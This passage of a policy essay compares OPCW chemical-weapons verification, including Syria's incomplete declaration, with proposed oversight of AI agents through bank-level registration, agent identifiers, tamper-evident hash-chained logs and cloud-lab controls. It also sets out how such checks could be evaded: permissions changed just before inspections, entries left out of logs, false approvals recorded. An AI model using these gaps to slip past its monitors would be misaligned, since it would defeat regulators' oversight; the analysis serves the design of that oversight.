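The deterrent is greater than it may appear from these figures. If the OPCW picked British sites at random, a company that cheated for ten years would have about a 37% chance of at least one visit. Converting a plant takes time and leaves traces, so a visit has a reasonable chance of finding something. But an AI agent's owner can change its permissions just before a visit and restore them afterwards, which makes rare visits much less useful.

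The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. In March, its Director-General warned that the 2026 plan might not be feasible because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports the return to 241.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If a state suspects another member of cheating elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection at any site in that country. The host gets 12 hours' notice, and a team larger than a routine one can work around the clock for up to 84 hours. Under Article IX of the Convention, the Executive Council of 41 member states can block the request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

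No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention when the UK government last revised its guide. The OPCW's Director-General still reports on whether staff are ready for one (OPCW, 2025). States are probably reluctant for political reasons. A government that requests an inspection makes a grave accusation, may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

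The OPCW's staff can't start a challenge inspection themselves. In March 2026, the Director-General called allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but said the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request. Sudan had submitted its 2024 declaration on time and reported no relevant activities. A domestic AI regulator should have the power to open an inquiry without a complaint.

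### What Syria didn't declare

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But the declaration was incomplete. Since 2014, OPCW staff have identified 26 issues with it, and by March 2026 they had resolved only 7. The remaining issues involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. More than 100 places may have been connected to the programme.

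Syria also went on using chemical weapons. In January 2026, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, three years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The attack injured 35 people.

Verification partly worked, because inspectors had noticed for years that Syria's declaration had gaps. But they couldn't make the government explain them, and no state requested a challenge inspection. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany) describes how member states suspended Syria's voting and other rights in April 2021 and restored them in July 2026.

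Much of the recent progress followed the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. The new authorities gave inspectors access and more than 50,000 pages of documents. In August 2026, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that in November, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile from the old programme.

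Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, former officials told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to keep them there, but inspectors could not visit until the area was safe. When they arrived on January 27, 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on December 24 and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found what may have been pieces of them at the scrapyard.

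### What would replace each step for AI

An AI regulator could copy the Convention's sequence but would have to check different things.

| Step | Chemical plant | AI combination |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Tonnes per year | Account or machine, owner, limits and stopping time |
| National authority | An office that knows the plants | Existing financial, water and laboratory regulators |
| Site selection | Risk and time since the last visit | Exposure, recent changes to permissions, and some random choice |
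| Inspection | Stocks, equipment and records | A live test of the limits and a history of changes to them |
| Balance | Chemicals in and out | The bank's payment records against the agent's log |
| Suspected cheating | Challenge inspection | An order to the gatekeeper to preserve records before the owner finds out |

An inspector can count accounts, pumps and drones but not copies of a model, so a declaration should describe the actuator and include the model's name as supporting information.

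For the live test, the regulator could ask the bank to attempt a payment just above the declared cap and confirm that it fails. Like a chemical sample taken at a plant, this would check only one moment, so the inspector would also need the bank's dated record of every change. If the owner raised the cap from $5,000 to $200,000 one evening and lowered it the next morning, the record would let the inspector find out months later.

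For payments, an inspector can also do something like a mass balance by comparing the agent's log with the bank's records. Suppose the bank's records contain 4,120 payments from an account, and the agent's log contains 4,100. A person may have made the other 20 by hand, or the log may be incomplete. The owner should be able to say which. Without an independent record like the bank's, an inspector could only check whether the log was internally consistent.

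### Registration at the actuator

Registration works best if the gatekeeper does it. A bank, for example, could mark each account that software is allowed to operate, record its owner and limits, and report changes automatically. The regulator would then know how many such accounts exist and the most that each could lose in a day, without anyone having to visit the owner.

The main gap is undeclared access. If a customer gives an agent an ordinary password, the bank may think the customer is typing. Unusual speed or round-the-clock activity could reveal the agent, but a slow agent might look like a person. Registration also doesn't show which model is in use or what instructions it has.

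The bank already has most of this information, so sharing it with a regulator takes away relatively little privacy. Military actuators are different, because an enemy could use a register of armed drones to learn how many there are and where to find them.

### Identifiers for agents

An agent could also carry an identifier, a code that lets a bank or website see which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Because a plain code is easy to copy, a stronger version uses a secret cryptographic key to sign each request, and the bank checks the signature against a register.

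A valid signature shows that the sender had the key, but not that the agent is unchanged, because its owner could replace the model and keep the same key. Someone could also steal the key. Above all, a missing identifier doesn't mean that a human sent the request, so identifiers work only where the gatekeeper can recognise software and refuses its unsigned requests.

Identifiers would be particularly useful to a regulator adding up one company's accounts at different banks. But if every bank used the same identifier for the company, others could also follow the company from one service to another. A better design would give each bank a different code for the company and let only the regulator link the codes.

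### Logs that reveal tampering

Owners can edit an ordinary log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry has a short code, called a hash, that software calculates from the entry and the code before it:

code 3 = hash(entry 3, code 2)

Changing entry 3 changes code 3 and every later code. The owner could recalculate all of them, so an outsider has to keep a copy of the latest one. If the owner sends the newest code to the regulator every hour, the regulator can detect changes to any entry more than an hour old.

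This protects what is in the log but doesn't ensure that the log is true or complete. The software could leave out a payment or record an approval that no person gave. Comparing the log with the bank's records would reveal the missing payment. The false approval would be harder to catch, unless the bank itself collects approvals.

Sending the codes reveals almost nothing, because a regulator can't practically work out the entries from them if the software mixes in some random data. Reading the entries is more intrusive, since they may contain customers' emails or a company's prices. Inspectors could read a random sample, as they sometimes do with documents at a chemical plant. If one approval in a hundred is false, a sample of 50 will miss every false one about 61% of the time. The inspector would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of picking at least one, and would still have to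 recognise it as false.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, but it doesn't expressly require the logs to be tamper-evident. Legislators could add that requirement fairly easily. They would need to create a separate duty for systems outside the high-risk class, including most payment agents.

### Reviewing a weapon's attacks

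Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013) proposed a similar method for weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Armies would record each attack, including what the operator saw and commanded, and would protect the record with a cryptographic code. The record would stay secret, but if a missile hit a school, for example, a treaty body could ask for it and use the code to check that nobody had altered it.

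For software that proposes targets, a log could show that an officer looked at an image for only two seconds before approving the target. This would help expose token approval, although it couldn't establish what the officer was thinking. An army that had complied could also use the log to answer a false accusation.

A record of attacks shows only how an army used a weapon, while the UN's draft text depends on what the weapon can do. A thousand attacks with genuine human approval wouldn't prove that a drone had no autonomous mode. Inspectors could examine the software, but the army could install a different version the next day.

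An army could also leave an attack out of its records. Investigators might discover the omission from wreckage or satellite images, but on a crowded battlefield they might not know whose drone it was. A government could also have software imitate an operator's commands as the attack happens. The code would then protect a false record.

Footage of an attack may reveal sensitive military information, such as a sensor's range or an army's tactics. A treaty could limit requests to serious incidents and let states blur some details, but the states with the most to hide would probably use that exception most. Reviewing records after an attack seems better suited to enforcing a rule on how armies use weapons than a ban on having them.

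### Remote laboratories as a test

In a remote laboratory, or cloud lab, customers order experiments over the internet and automated equipment carries them out. Customers can also use some self-driving laboratories this way. The OPCW's working group cites a paper from RAND, a research organisation, that identified 15 organisations running cloud labs. A regulator could easily keep a list of 15 organisations.

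Authorities have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment. Suppose a customer in one country uses an AI design tool from a second and orders the work from a laboratory in a third. The customer buys no chemicals or equipment, and the laboratory's purchases look like those of any busy laboratory. The working group warns that monitoring purchases may then give "only a partial picture". It points to controls inside the digital platform, including checks on who can log in, authentication, and logs of what customers order.

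These controls suit the laboratory better than most AI combinations. The operator has a fixed address and can verify a customer's identity and purpose before accepting an order. A customer's agent could have an identifier that links it to a responsible person. The operator's log would record who ordered what. Because a laboratory, unlike an office agent, uses up materials, an inspector could use a mass balance to check the log against the physical stock.

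The balance is less reliable for small quantities, because a dangerous amount may be smaller than the normal error in measuring the stock. A customer with a respectable employer could also lie about the purpose of an order. The working group suggests looking for unusual patterns of use, such as anonymous access for sensitive work, but many of these have innocent explanations, since companies often hide their research from competitors.

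Customers can also divide a project among several laboratories so that none sees enough of it to become suspicious. Pooling the laboratories' logs would help detect this, but it would put the research plans of competing drug companies in one place. It would be less intrusive for each laboratory to screen its own orders and report only the worrying ones. The regulator could test the screening by placing harmless orders designed to trigger it.

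None of these checks cover a group that builds its own automated laboratory, because no outside operator controls the model's access to the machines. Building one is becoming easier as modular equipment comes onto the market. Purchase records would be useful again here, because the group has to buy the equipment.

The OPCW could not impose these controls itself. Its working group notes that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The group recommends that the OPCW monitor automated laboratories, work with developers and list the companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. National governments would have to license the laboratories.

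### Inspectors and money

When the European Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, Article 92 of the AI Act lets it demand access to the source code and appoint independent experts. In 2025 the Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. That may be enough to examine a few large developers, though those developers have far more engineers.

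A team of 100 inspectors would not be nearly enough to check combinations individually. If each inspector finished one inspection every two weeks, the team would complete about 2,500 a year. With 100,000 registered accounts, each would be inspected about once every 40 years. Inspectors would do better to audit the banks, which are far fewer, and have the banks' computers check the accounts every day. This works only for actuators with a gatekeeper, such as a bank, so someone would still have to visit sites without one, such as a waterworks.

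An inspectorate also needs a steady income. Late payments by member states forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserves in 2025. An AI regulator could charge gatekeepers a fee instead, as many financial regulators do, though it would then depend on the firms it inspects.

Finally, a regulator has to protect what it collects. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails. A central register of accounts that software can empty without approval would be at least as attractive a target. The regulator should record only the owners, limits and log codes, and leave the logs with the owners, banks and laboratories until an inspector needs them.
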